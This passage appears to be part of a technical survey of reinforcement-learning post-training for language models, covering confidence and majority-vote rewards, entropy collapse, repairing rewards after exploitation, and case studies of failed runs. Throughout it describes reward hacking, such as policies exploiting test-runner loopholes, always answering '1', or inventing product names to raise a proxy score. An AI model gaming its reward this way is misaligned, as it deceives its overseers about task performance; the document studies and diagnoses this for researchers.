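The more likely answer therefore always becomes more likely. Suppose a model answers three such questions correctly 70%, 60% and 20% of the time, for an average accuracy of 50%. If it becomes completely certain, the first two figures rise to 100% and the third falls to 0%, for an average of 67%. After that, accuracy can't rise any further through certainty, and in a real language model further training can change the responses in other ways.

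### Two forms of collapse in programming

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four rewards based on the model's own confidence. Each averages a measure of confidence over the tokens of a response.

- *Self-certainty* measures how far the model's prediction is from giving every token in the vocabulary equal probability.
- *Token entropy* rewards predictions with low entropy.
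- *Trajectory entropy* uses the log-probability of the tokens that the model actually chose.
- *Probability disparity* uses the gap between the two most likely tokens.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. GRPO with real test cases reached 15.4% accuracy by step 100. Token entropy, one of the four confidence rewards, peaked higher, at 16.6% at step 30, but accuracy with all four later stalled or declined. The table also shows the results of adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005, or of training on each batch three times instead of once. "Short" means final responses of up to about 1,500 tokens, and "long" means those close to the limit of 8,192.

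| Reward | Highest accuracy, default settings | Final accuracy, default settings | Final accuracy, KL penalty | Final accuracy, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2% | 9.3%, short | 13.0%, short | 9.2%, short |
| Token entropy | 16.6% | 13.9%, long | 12.7%, short | 8.3%, long |
| Trajectory entropy | 15.1% | 13.9%, long | 14.2%, short | 13.2%, short |
| Probability disparity | 15.0% | 13.3%, long | 14.1%, short | 14.2%, long |

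Short and long collapse can both raise average confidence. A policy can shorten its responses by leaving out the reasoning steps where it is unsure, or lengthen them by adding text that is easy to predict, such as repetition. The paper's main text reports that all four rewards had shortened responses from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100. The appendix describes responses under three of these rewards as ending up near the length limit with the same default settings. The paper does not reconcile these accounts.

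With token entropy as the reward, the KL penalty changed the collapse from long to short without improving final accuracy. The penalty helped a little when the reward was trajectory entropy or probability disparity. The apparent gain for self-certainty is harder to judge because the run with the penalty stopped at step 80, while the run without it continued to step 200.

Making three passes through each batch mostly worsened results or made them decline sooner. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy fell to about 9% by step 103 instead of step 200. With real test cases, three passes raised accuracy to 17.7%, but that run also used a different clipping setting, so the extra passes may not explain the whole gain. Still, more optimization per batch plausibly helps when the reward is informative and does damage when the reward favours collapse.

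Training on self-certainty also made the model's confidence a less accurate proxy for correctness. The model was more confident in both its correct and its incorrect programs, so confidence distinguished them less well than it did after training with real tests. Switching the reward from self-certainty to real tests did not always repair the policy. A policy from step 50 reached 15.1% after 40 more steps, but one from step 105 reached only 12.0%. Policies trained on token entropy recovered better, reaching 14.8% even from step 105.

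Not every run ended badly. With Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, training on self-certainty reached 41.5% on one version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.6% for GRPO with real tests. The lead lasted until training ended at step 105, although the two methods were almost equal on a newer version of the benchmark. The collapsed policy still had the highest possible self-certainty reward, but training can stop before optimization towards that policy does much harm.

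### Agreement as reward

A trainer can also sample several answers to a problem and reward those that match the most common one, instead of measuring confidence token by token. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked such a run with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered "1" to almost every problem, and its accuracy matched the share of problems whose correct answer was 1, about 2.4%.

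This is clearly both proxy exploitation and mode collapse. An engineer could have missed it in the total KL divergence, which stayed low because the model could still write a sensible solution and change only the final answer. In one example, it correctly derived −5/3 but answered 1. Measuring KL separately for the reasoning and the answer revealed the problem, because the divergence rose sharply on the answer tokens.

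GRPO also makes the collapsed state hard to leave. Once every response in a group gives the same answer, the group provides no reward signal. Ye and colleagues prove that the collapsed state is locally stable in a simplified model where each answer has one adjustable score shared across all questions, so making "1" more likely on one problem makes it more likely on every other. They also assume that the KL penalty is too weak to dominate the reward.

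### Hiding the answer from the update

As a remedy, Ye and colleagues propose outcome-masked GRPO, which still calculates rewards from agreement between final answers. But it leaves the answer tokens out of the update, so training reinforces only the reasoning and the formatting. The full method also gives partial credit according to how common an answer is, and it has the model compare pairs of solutions to obtain more votes.

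A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, without any correct answers, averaged 43.25% over nine benchmarks, compared with 43.90% for training with correct answers and 41.42% for the best checkpoint of ordinary majority voting. Removing only the mask brought the collapse back. With a partial mask, training was stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of the usual gradient, but it gradually deteriorated at half and collapsed quickly at three quarters.

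Ye and colleagues also state a theorem that masking prevents global mode collapse. They prove that the reward no longer acts directly on the answer tokens, but the answer can still change through the reasoning before it and through parameters that the two share. To rule out collapse through these indirect changes, they assume that a collapsed policy must differ from the reference model at a fixed share of its reasoning tokens. The KL penalty for collapse then grows with the length of the reasoning.

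A policy could avoid that penalty by adding a short sentence, such as "So the result is 1", after otherwise normal reasoning. If the reference model would write this sentence once in a million attempts, always writing it adds at most 13.8 to the KL divergence. With the paper's coefficient of 0.005, the penalty is at most 0.07, while the reward for agreement can be as high as 1. The theorem therefore does not guarantee stability for an ordinary language model. The experiments are better evidence of stability. Ye and colleagues found no sign that the collapse had moved into the reasoning, and a 14-billion-parameter model was still stable after ten passes through the training data. With majority voting, the same model's score fell from a peak of 79.8% to 75.1%.

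The mask prevents exploitation by stopping the update from following part of the reward's gradient, not by making the reward more accurate. The method works because it optimizes agreement less directly. As with gradient regularization, a change to the optimizer fixed a failure that the reward had made possible.

### How much carries over to ordinary rewards

In ordinary training, rewards can be random on some prompts. If a learned reward model can't distinguish better responses from worse ones, its scores may differ only by noise, which GRPO's normalization then magnifies. Those prompts can then contribute to any drift toward the model's existing behavior, although informative rewards on other prompts may counteract it.

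For this reason, *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random rewards as a control and testing on several model families. The owners of the constructed chatbot run could train the same starting model on random scores. If the soothing phrases spread again, the approval model was not necessary for them to appear. But subtracting the control's gain from the main result would not measure how much the real reward contributed. Correct rewards raised the MATH-500 score by 7.7 points more than random rewards did, but their contribution could be larger, because they might have produced most of the same improvement through a different mechanism.

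Confidence rewards are less typical because the score changes with the policy. A reward model that favours familiar text uses a fixed standard of familiarity, so a response does not earn more just because the policy has become more certain of it. When Jin and colleagues used real test cases with GRPO, responses stayed at around 5,300 tokens and entropy stayed far above its level in the confidence runs. GRPO alone therefore does not explain the collapse in the confidence runs.

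However, accuracy can collapse even when the reward is fixed. Ye and colleagues also trained their 1.7-billion-parameter model with three separate reward models that score the steps of a solution, again without using correct answers. Accuracy started at about 53% in each run and fell to 2.2% or lower within about 40 steps.

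## Experiments on entropy: how a narrowed policy can keep an exploit after the reward is repaired

A team that discovers reward hacking usually wants to repair the reward and continue training the same policy. This works only if the policy still produces some responses that score higher under the repaired reward, because the policy learns from its own samples. By then, training has often made those samples much less varied.

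### Why entropy falls

Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so its entropy is 0.33. If an update multiplies the odds of the likely token by 1.5, entropy falls to 0.25. If it instead multiplies the odds of the rare token by 1.5, entropy rises to 0.41.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive the general relation. If $z_a$ is the score from which the softmax function computes the probability of token $a$, a small update changes entropy by

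$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta z_a\big)$$

The changes in probability add up to zero, so $\Delta H\approx-\sum_a\Delta\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$. The softmax function changes each probability by $\pi(a)$ times the difference between $\Delta z_a$ and its average, so the sum is the covariance between $\log\pi(a)$ and $\Delta z_a$. In policy-gradient methods, the change in a token's score, $\Delta z_a$, is proportional to its advantage, so entropy falls when likely tokens tend to have high advantages. This is normal for a model with some skill, because its likely tokens are more often right. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was positive during most of training.

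*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) tests the formula on 44 pairs of successive checkpoints from 11 runs. The formula predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 pairs, and its median error in the size of the change was 12.7%. The test left out failed runs, so the formula may be less accurate when training breaks down.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism in *UloRL* by training three Qwen models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and leaving out of the update every token in a correct response that the model already gave a probability of at least 0.99. Entropy rose during training, whereas it fell in ordinary runs. Each of these tokens can change entropy only slightly, so the effect presumably comes from their number. Entropy that keeps rising can also make training unstable, so the final method skips these tokens only while entropy is below a target.

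All of this can happen without a flawed reward. Entropy can fall because a policy is getting better at the task or at an exploit.

### Is entropy the price of performance?

Cui and colleagues also fitted a simple law to test performance $R$ and entropy $H$:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted to each set of results. Performance can't exceed $b-a$, its value when entropy reaches zero, so Cui and colleagues describe policies as trading entropy for performance until the entropy runs out. According to a June 2025 blog summary of the paper, the experiments covered eleven models. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. For that drop in entropy, the formula also gives 76% of the gain if entropy starts at about 0.3 and ends at zero.

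The law describes runs without intervention to preserve entropy. Cui and colleagues' remedy, KL-Cov, adds a KL penalty for the tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in a training library's documentation, reports average accuracy of 45.8% with GRPO and 52.2% with KL-Cov for a 32-billion-parameter model on seven mathematics benchmarks. Once entropy had levelled off under GRPO, it was more than ten times higher under KL-Cov. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain over GRPO was only 2 points. The ceiling therefore depends on the update rule as well as on the model and the reward.

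In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) used an adaptive entropy bonus to keep entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition kept rising and passed that of a run whose entropy had collapsed. Across benchmarks, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 for programming to 0.63 for following instructions. Chen and colleagues also warn against treating a fall in entropy as a sign of progress, based on their runs with random rewards. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) does derive a law of the same form, but it assumes a final policy with perfect reward and a particular learning-rate schedule.

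### Changing entropy without changing the reward

Jin, Gao and colleagues identify three influences on entropy: clipping thresholds, the number of updates per batch and the diversity of the training data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. GRPO's usual upper clipping limit, 1.2 times a token's old probability, restrains rare tokens but not common ones. Raising this limit to 1.28 prevented entropy from collapsing and even increased it. Loosening the lower limit from its usual 0.8 to 0.72 instead made the collapse worse, and tightening it to 0.88 made the collapse milder.

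*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) reports that both clipping limits affect entropy even when the rewards are random. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), accuracy suffered when entropy collapsed. It also suffered when entropy grew too high, because a very random policy rarely writes reasoning that earns a reward.

Extra updates per batch made entropy fall faster with the usual limits and rise faster with the higher upper limit. They also raised the training reward, but average accuracy on mathematics tests improved by less than 1%. Reusing a batch can't be the only cause of collapse, however. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), entropy started near 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and approached zero even when every update used fresh samples.

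Training on less diverse problems also lowered entropy. This did not always hurt performance, since a model trained on about 600 problems did about as well as one trained on all 17,000.

### Repairing the reward too late

In a constructed example, a policy uses an exploit with probability 0.99 and an honest method with probability 0.01. Its developers repair the reward so that only the honest method earns reward, then resume GRPO with groups of eight.

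If each response uses the exploit with probability 0.99, the chance that all eight in a group use it is $0.99^8$, or 92.3%, and such a group provides no reward signal. The other 7.7% of groups contain at least one honest response. If the exploit's probability is 0.999, that share falls to 0.8%.

| Exploit probability | Groups of 8 with an honest response | Groups of 64 with an honest response | Relative time until half of responses are honest |
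|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 57% | 99.9% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 47% | 8 |
| 0.999 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 76 |
| 0.999999 | 0.0008% | 0.006% | 75,000 |

The times come from gradient flow on expected reward, so they leave out bad luck in sampling.

The policy was exploiting the proxy before the repair. The repaired proxy agrees with the true reward, so there is nothing left to exploit. If the reward then fails to rise, the run meets the definition of an optimizer pathology, even though the policy has not changed. An engineer who joined the project at this point would see a correct reward and a policy that learns almost nothing.

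### How stuck is the policy?

The situation is better than the 7.7% figure suggests. When a group contains one honest response, that response gets an advantage of about 2.6. Averaged over all groups, GRPO's push towards the honest method is therefore 2.6 times as strong as REINFORCE's. A batch of 128 groups would also contain about ten honest responses, so training would probably recover. At an exploit probability of 0.999, a batch would contain one honest response on average. At 0.999999, one would appear about once in a thousand batches, and many runs would end before that happened.

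A fixed baseline would give a signal even in groups without an honest response. If the baseline is $b$, every exploit gets an advantage of $-b$ and every honest response gets $1-b$. For an honest probability $p$, the average push on the log-odds of the honest method is

$$\underbrace{p(1-p)(1-b)}_{\text{honest responses}}+\underbrace{(1-p)\,p\,b}_{\text{exploits}}=p(1-p)$$

The baseline cancels out of the average update. With $b=0.99$, nearly all of that update comes from penalizing exploits, and with $b=0$ all of it comes from the rare honest responses. The higher baseline makes progress steadier but no faster on average. Recovery is slow because the factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the policy is narrow, which affects any method that samples only from that policy.

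*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) replaces the group average with a running estimate of the policy's success rate on each prompt. Just after the repair, that estimate would still be about 0.99, so exploits would get strongly negative advantages. The penalty would fade as the estimate fell, which would take seven failures to drop below one half if each new result had a weight of 0.1. The method also subtracts the batch's average advantage. If the repair affected every prompt equally, nearly all responses would have the same advantage, and the subtraction would cancel the penalty. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the method beat GRPO by an average of 3.4 points on five mathematics benchmarks, but the reward did not change during training.

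Penalizing exploits can have side effects in a real language model because responses share parameters. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) proves that if all responses have similar gradients and those with negative advantages dominate, an update lowers the probability of every sampled response, including the good ones. The lost probability goes to text that the policy has not sampled, and that text may be worse than the exploit.

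An entropy bonus with coefficient $\alpha$ multiplies the average push by $1+\alpha\log\frac{1-p}{p}$. For the constructed policy, a coefficient of 0.1 makes the push only 46% stronger. The bonus would have been more useful before the repair. If the flawed reward gave the exploit 1 and the honest method 0.7, the best policy under the same bonus would still have used the honest method about 5% of the time.

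A KL penalty towards the original model would also pull the policy away from the exploit. But if the team had reset its reference model to the exploiting policy, the penalty would help preserve the exploit. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that a similar effect can occur within a batch. With a KL term and several passes over the same samples, groups with equal rewards pull the policy back towards its state when it generated them. This pull was useful in the paper's experiments, since GRPO did substantially worse when the researchers left such groups out. But after the reward is repaired, it would pull a policy that still exploits back towards the exploit.

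The team could train directly on honest examples. Each one moves the log-odds by $1-p$, about 100 times the average effect of a response the constructed policy samples itself. The team could also add prompts on which the exploit does not work, or return to an earlier checkpoint whose responses are more varied.

Average entropy may not reveal that a policy has narrowed to an exploit. The policy could choose the exploit in one early token and write the rest of a 500-token response in many different ways. If it chooses the exploit with probability 0.99 and the alternative with probability 0.01, the entropy of that choice is 0.056 nats, which adds only about 0.0001 to the average per token. A more informative test is to sample groups of responses from the saved policy, score them with the repaired reward and count the groups that contain unequal scores.

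### A narrow policy under a correct reward

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) studied a real case that resembles the constructed one but has no exploit. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on example programs for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data. They then trained each version with GRPO in groups of eight, using unit tests as the reward.

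Before reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning raised single-attempt accuracy from 15.1% to 18.7% but lowered entropy from 0.227 to 0.120. The most accurate version then did worst during GRPO, peaking at 48.1% of problems solved at least once in ten attempts, compared with 80.6% for the version fine-tuned for one pass.

In one run, the most fine-tuned policy's accuracy fell to 2.0% by step 200. If $p$ is the chance of success, all eight rewards in a group are equal with probability $(1-p)^8+p^8$, which Aphale and Liu calculate to be 85% at that accuracy. They describe the policy as effectively frozen, but its ten-attempt score rose from 17.6% to 33.1% over the next 200 steps, so the groups with unequal rewards were enough for some recovery.

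Missing gradients also can't explain how the decline began. At the initial accuracy of 18.7%, only about 19% of groups would have equal rewards, but accuracy had fallen to 8.5% by step 50. Aphale and Liu suggest that momentum from earlier updates and weight decay, which shrinks the parameters, degrade a policy that gets no signal. That could explain at most the later part of the decline.

Two attempts to rescue the policy failed. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 lowered its best ten-attempt score from 52.7% to 46.1%. Label smoothing, which spreads some of the training target evenly over the whole vocabulary, raised accuracy before GRPO to 60.0%, but the best ten-attempt score was then only 21.4%. Aphale and Liu tried one strength of each, so other settings might have worked. They say label smoothing failed because it adds randomness without directing it towards correct alternatives.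 In *What Broke & Why*, Verma similarly describes a run that kept its entropy while accuracy zigzagged. Another of his runs limited updates to high-covariance tokens and did well early on, but its response length later collapsed.

Groups with equal rewards are common even in ordinary training. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found them in 58.8% of steps in a standard mathematics run with groups of eight, and the share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. Some of this increase may come from problems the model had learned to solve every time. To detect a stuck policy, engineers need separate counts of the groups in which every attempt fails and those in which every attempt succeeds.

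### Switching the reward during training

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems and changed the reward partway through training. The proxy reward came from an incomplete set of tests, run by a program with three known loopholes. The gold reward came from a complete set of tests. They counted a response as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy reward but below 0.1 on the gold reward. The first sustained period in which hacks exceeded 25% of responses began at about step 164.

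The study mainly examines a learned ability that the researchers call PRIME, after the initials of the study's title. A model with this ability can judge whether a program is correct, predict whether the proxy will accept it, and identify loopholes. To measure PRIME, the researchers asked the model about a fixed set of hacks and had two other language models grade its answers. The PRIME score is the share of hacks for which the model showed all three skills.

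At about step 180, when 40% of responses were hacks, the researchers copied the model and continued training with different rewards. Under the gold reward, hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. When they restored the original proxy after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, about 7.5 times as fast as in the original training.

The policy kept its ability to recognize and use the loopholes, but low entropy does not explain this persistence. If every response had a 40% chance of being a hack, only 0.07% of groups of eight would consist entirely of hacks. The gold reward had plenty of honest responses to reinforce, and it suppressed hacking quickly.

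The fast return is weaker evidence for a lasting skill than it seems, because 3% of responses were still hacks. In a policy with only two options, exact gradients raise the share of hacks from 3% to 25% about 7.4 times as fast as from 0.4% to 25%. The remaining 3% could therefore explain much of the speed-up. The PRIME score is better evidence, as is an experiment in which the researchers removed the model's internal activity associated with the skill. Hacking fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on a separate coding measure fell only from 61% to 59%.

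Training on random rewards lowered the PRIME score to about 0.15 and the rate of hack-like responses to 4–7%. Beigi and colleagues did not restore the proxy after this run. Doing so would have let them compare two policies that rarely hacked but differed greatly in how well they understood the loopholes.

Few published experiments repair a reward and then continue training the policy that had exploited it. In one, Jin, Zhao and colleagues switched from confidence rewards to real test cases. Switching late worked poorly after training on self-certainty but well after training on token entropy, which gives only mixed support to the idea that narrowing slows recovery. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests its repaired rewards by training new policies, so it does not show whether an old exploit persists after a repair.

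None of these experiments starts from a policy that uses a single exploit 99% of the time. The evidence that low entropy can make an exploit persist is therefore the derivation and related cases such as Aphale and Liu's, while the PRIME experiments are direct evidence that a learned skill can persist.

### Exploration also finds exploits

A varied policy recovers more easily after the reward is repaired, but it is also more likely to find an exploit. If only one response in a million uses a loophole, training can't reinforce the loophole until the policy samples such a response. Anything that makes unusual responses more common can make that happen sooner.

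Reinforcing a rare response with a high advantage raises entropy, and a newly discovered exploit is such a response. As its probability grows from 1% to 50%, the entropy of the choice between the exploit and the honest method rises from 0.06 to 0.69, then falls back to 0.06 at 99%. Rising entropy can therefore be an early sign that an exploit is spreading. An entropy bonus speeds up the exploit's growth to 50% and resists only the growth beyond that.

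A higher upper clipping limit lets rare tokens with positive advantages become likely faster, whether or not they belong to an exploit. If clipping strictly capped how much a token's probability could grow in each batch, a rare token would need 13 batches to become ten times as likely under a limit of 1.2, but only 10 under 1.28.

The PRIME experiments illustrate how variety in a policy's responses can help it move from one exploit to another. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes, hacking shifted to the third, and after 60 steps between 49% and 61% of responses used it. A policy that had put almost all its probability on one of the closed loopholes would probably have switched more slowly. This is an inference, because the researchers did not vary entropy, and the experiments on entropy control did not measure how often policies hacked.

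More exploration can also lead a policy from a weak exploit to a stronger one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) points out that many known exploits do not earn the highest possible proxy reward, and that hacking can appear suddenly after proxy and true reward have risen together for a while. A policy stuck on a weak exploit may do less damage than one that keeps searching.

Exploration is thus most dangerous while the reward is flawed and most useful once it is accurate, but teams rarely know in advance whether it is accurate. If they keep entropy low until they have found the flaws, the policy may by then produce few honest responses to reinforce with the repaired reward.

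## Reports and logs from training runs

Most teams never run the comparisons that could show whether the reward or the optimizer caused a failure. They have to infer the cause from symptoms in the logs of a single run. Published records of such runs give some idea of how often a symptom points to the right cause, although nobody designed the runs to measure this.

### Sorting failures by the direction of two scores

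In *When RLHF Fails*, a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Abahana (2026) turns the usual comparison of proxy and true reward into a rule that a program can apply. The program compares two successive checkpoints' responses to the same prompt and checks which way the proxy reward and an outside judge's score moved.

| | Judge's score rises | Judge's score falls |
|---|---|---|
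| **Proxy reward rises** | stable alignment | reward hacking |
| **Proxy reward falls** | proxy under-alignment | optimization collapse |

If neither score has moved, the label is "conservative stagnation". If only one has, it is "mixed or ambiguous". A separate flag marks cases where a second judge's score moves in the opposite direction to the first judge's.

Whether a run is labeled hacking or collapse depends on when the team saves its checkpoints. Suppose quality in the constructed chatbot run kept falling after update 300. The proxy reward rose from 0.62 to 0.70 by update 340, which counts as hacking, then dropped to 0.20 by update 420, which counts as collapse. A team that kept only the checkpoints from updates 300 and 420 would record only the collapse.

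Abahana applied the rule to stored results from policies roughly the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Most of the runs used PPO with a learned reward model and KL penalties of different strengths. Two commercial models, by default Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, served as judges and each rated every response's helpfulness once on a scale from 1 to 10. The runs covered 64 prompts and gave 1,920 prompt-level transitions, some of which appear below. The reference settings in the last row used supervised training or direct training on preference pairs.

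| Training | Stable alignment | Hacking | Collapse | Under-alignment | Stagnation | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no KL penalty | 26 | 37 | 27 | 30 | 10 | 126 |
| PPO, $\beta=0.01$ | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 67 | 50 |
| PPO, $\beta=0.03$ | 4 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 45 | 48 |
| Reference settings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 418 | 94 |

PPO without a KL penalty, which Abahana calls aggressive PPO, had the highest share of hacking, at 14.5% of its 256 transitions. Hacking was less common with a penalty, but it was not always less common with a stronger penalty than with a weaker one.

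### How much of the pattern is noise?

Almost half of the transitions under aggressive PPO (126) are mixed, which in the published algorithm means that exactly one of the two scores stayed the same. The unchanged score is probably the judge's in most cases, because the judge mostly gives whole numbers, while the proxy reward is a decimal that changes with almost any change in the text. Many of the judge's scores that are now tied would differ on a finer scale. If the 126 mixed transitions then split evenly among the four directional labels, the hacking count would rise from 37 to about 69, or 27% of transitions, with no change in the policy.

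The directional labels may also be very noisy. If the proxy and the judge moved at random, they would move in opposite directions about as often as in the same direction. Under aggressive PPO, they moved in opposite directions 67 times and in the same direction 53 times. In 120 flips of a fair coin, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly a quarter of the time. The imbalance is clearer over all settings, at 249 to 199, but it is still too slight to sharply separate kinds of failure.

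The reference settings hint at how inconsistent the judge is. Neither score changed in 418 of their 512 transitions, presumably because the responses were identical. If the responses were also identical in the other 94, the judge gave the same text a different score 18% of the time. Sampling each checkpoint twice and comparing the two sets of responses would measure this noise directly.

Abahana mainly argues that averages hide failures on particular prompts. In three of 12 settings, the averages showed no hacking although some prompts did, which is useful for anyone monitoring a run to know. In all 30 checkpoint transitions with matching prompt-level data, the label for the average also differed from the most common label among the prompts. That result is partly arithmetic, because the score on one prompt often ties and an average over 64 prompts hardly ever does. In all six examples that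 Abahana lists, the most common prompt-level label was "mixed". The labels for the averages also depend on how small a change the program counts. Four of 31 checkpoint transitions count as hacking by default, but none does if the program ignores changes smaller than 0.1.

The scores alone cannot establish the cause suggested by the name "optimization collapse", because an update that works well raises the average reward over many prompts but can lower it on one of them. The hacking label also does not show that the policy has learned an exploit. In one example, a policy had recommended two real tax programs, H&R Block and TurboTax. At the next checkpoint it recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax", which do not exist. The proxy reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the two judges' scores fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4. The policy may have learned to invent brands because the reward model favored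 them, or training may have damaged the policy in a way that the proxy reward did not reflect.

### Forecasting a failure, and penalizing doubt

Abahana also trained a classifier to predict hacking from measurements taken before the transition, including both kinds of score, KL divergence, response length and repetition. A simple logistic model reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.82, meaning it ranked a random hacking case above a random non-hacking case 82% of the time. Its average precision was 0.256, compared with 0.066 for guessing. It flagged about 180 of some 576 test transitions and caught 30 of the 38 hacking cases, so about five out of six flags were false.

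Even that may overstate how well the classifier would do on a new run. Transitions were split randomly between training and test data, so the same prompts and runs appear in both. The classifier's most important feature was a high judge score before the transition, and a low proxy reward also raised the predicted risk of hacking. Noise alone would produce this pattern, because an unusually high judge score tends to be followed by a lower one, and an unusually low proxy reward by a higher one. A fall in the judge score combined with a rise in the proxy reward meets the definition of hacking. High KL divergence and high uncertainty, which engineers might expect to be warning signs, slightly lowered the predicted risk. Abahana cautions against reading the coefficients as causes.

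The same work tests a remedy called uncertainty-penalized PPO. The program scores each response four times, each time switching off a random tenth of the reward model's final layer. The standard deviation $u$ of the four scores serves as a measure of doubt, and training uses

$$\frac{\tilde r-\lambda u}{T}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $T=1.554$ is a scaling constant. The share of hacking went from 14.5% without the penalty to 11.3% at $\lambda=0.1$ and 10.9% at $\lambda=0.5$. The 95% interval for the second change runs from a fall of 9.4 percentage points to a rise of 2.3, and the interval for the first also includes zero. These intervals leave out the variation between training runs, since each setting had only one. At $\lambda=0.5$, collapses went from 27 to 28 and mixed cases from 126 to 144, so the penalty may have moved some transitions from one label to another.

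### A search agent whose reward rose as it got worse

Case reports are narrower but examine each failure more closely. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed runs, follows a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as it learns to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Most of the cases are single runs by one author, so an apparent fix may be due to chance.

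The first reward was the sum of five terms. Two rewarded overlap with the correct answer and answers supported by the retrieved text, and three penalized searching, repeating searches and malformed commands. At update 500, the model answered an average of 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By update 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but held-out accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Around update 1,302, responses grew until they hit the length limit and the run collapsed.

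The first diagnosis was that the limit was too short. Verma doubled it, and the collapse came back by update 1,416. He then blamed the form of the reward, because a wrong answer could still earn points for good conduct. His remedy multiplies the conduct terms by a gate that opens as the answer improves. If $f$ is the overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1, the new reward is

$$f+f\,\sigma(f)\,\big(\text{support}-\text{charges}\big)$$

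The gate $f\,\sigma(f)$ is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 at half overlap and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A policy therefore no longer gets conduct points for wrong answers. It also no longer loses reward for searching when its answer is wrong, so there is no penalty for a hundred useless searches on a question it cannot answer.

The gated reward gave better results, and a comparison run without the gate declined. But the ungated run did not collapse, which weakens the claim that the ungated sum caused the collapse at update 1,302. Doubling the limit showed only that a short limit was not the whole cause. The reward probably explains the loss of accuracy, but the runaway length may have had another source.

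The log also fits poorly with Verma's account of the exploit. He writes that the policy learned to search a lot to look diligent, but his table shows about one search per question at update 1,000, as one would expect from a policy avoiding the penalties for searching. Searching so little would hurt accuracy on questions that need two or three searches. The reward is at fault in both accounts, but an engineer would change different terms in it depending on which is right.

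A run that rewarded only overlap with the correct answer also flooded the search tool with calls and collapsed, and Verma stopped it at about update 600. He attributes this to a loss of gradient once the policy had learned what it could from the single reward term. Training thus collapsed both with and without conduct terms in the reward, but he classifies the first case as reward hacking and the second as a failure of learning signal.

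### Five attempts to control entropy

Verma describes a series of runs on the same agent, numbered v1 to v5. The first symptom was falling entropy, and the first diagnosis was that the policy needed a reward for randomness.

| Run | Change | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | none | fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 updates |
| v2, v3 | bonus for entropy | collapsed with a small bonus, exploded with a large one |
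| v4 | higher upper clipping limit | collapsed later |
| v5 | Clip-Cov | swung up and down, then drifted from about 0.73 to 0.64 |

Clip-Cov, a relative of the KL-Cov method described earlier, excludes from each update a few of the tokens whose probability and advantage are both high (0.02% of tokens in v5). Verma first reported that entropy had reached an equilibrium at 0.73, then corrected himself when later data showed it still falling.

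The series shows that v5 was stable for 750 updates, but it is weaker evidence that Clip-Cov kept it stable. The run with zigzagging accuracy, mentioned earlier, also kept its entropy, and it had the gated reward but no Clip-Cov. The v4 result may not generalize, since Jin, Gao and colleagues found that a similar change to the clipping limit prevented collapse.

The accuracy figures for v5 also come from a small number of questions. Between updates 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points on one set of questions and by 5.6 on another. Verma's validation sets had about 36 questions each, so the model gained about three correct answers on the first set and two on the second. When he tested the same model on 500 questions per set, its score on the second set was 55.6% instead of 66.7%. Evidence that reward rose while accuracy fell is only as reliable as the accuracy measurement, and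 teams often validate on few questions because validation is slow. One full validation of this agent took 68 minutes, compared with about 50 seconds for an update.

### When the number of turns changes first

After v5, Verma tried normalizing each reward term separately within a group before adding them. None of the four versions beat v5, but two stopped early because of a crash or a lack of memory, so they are not four independent tests of the idea.

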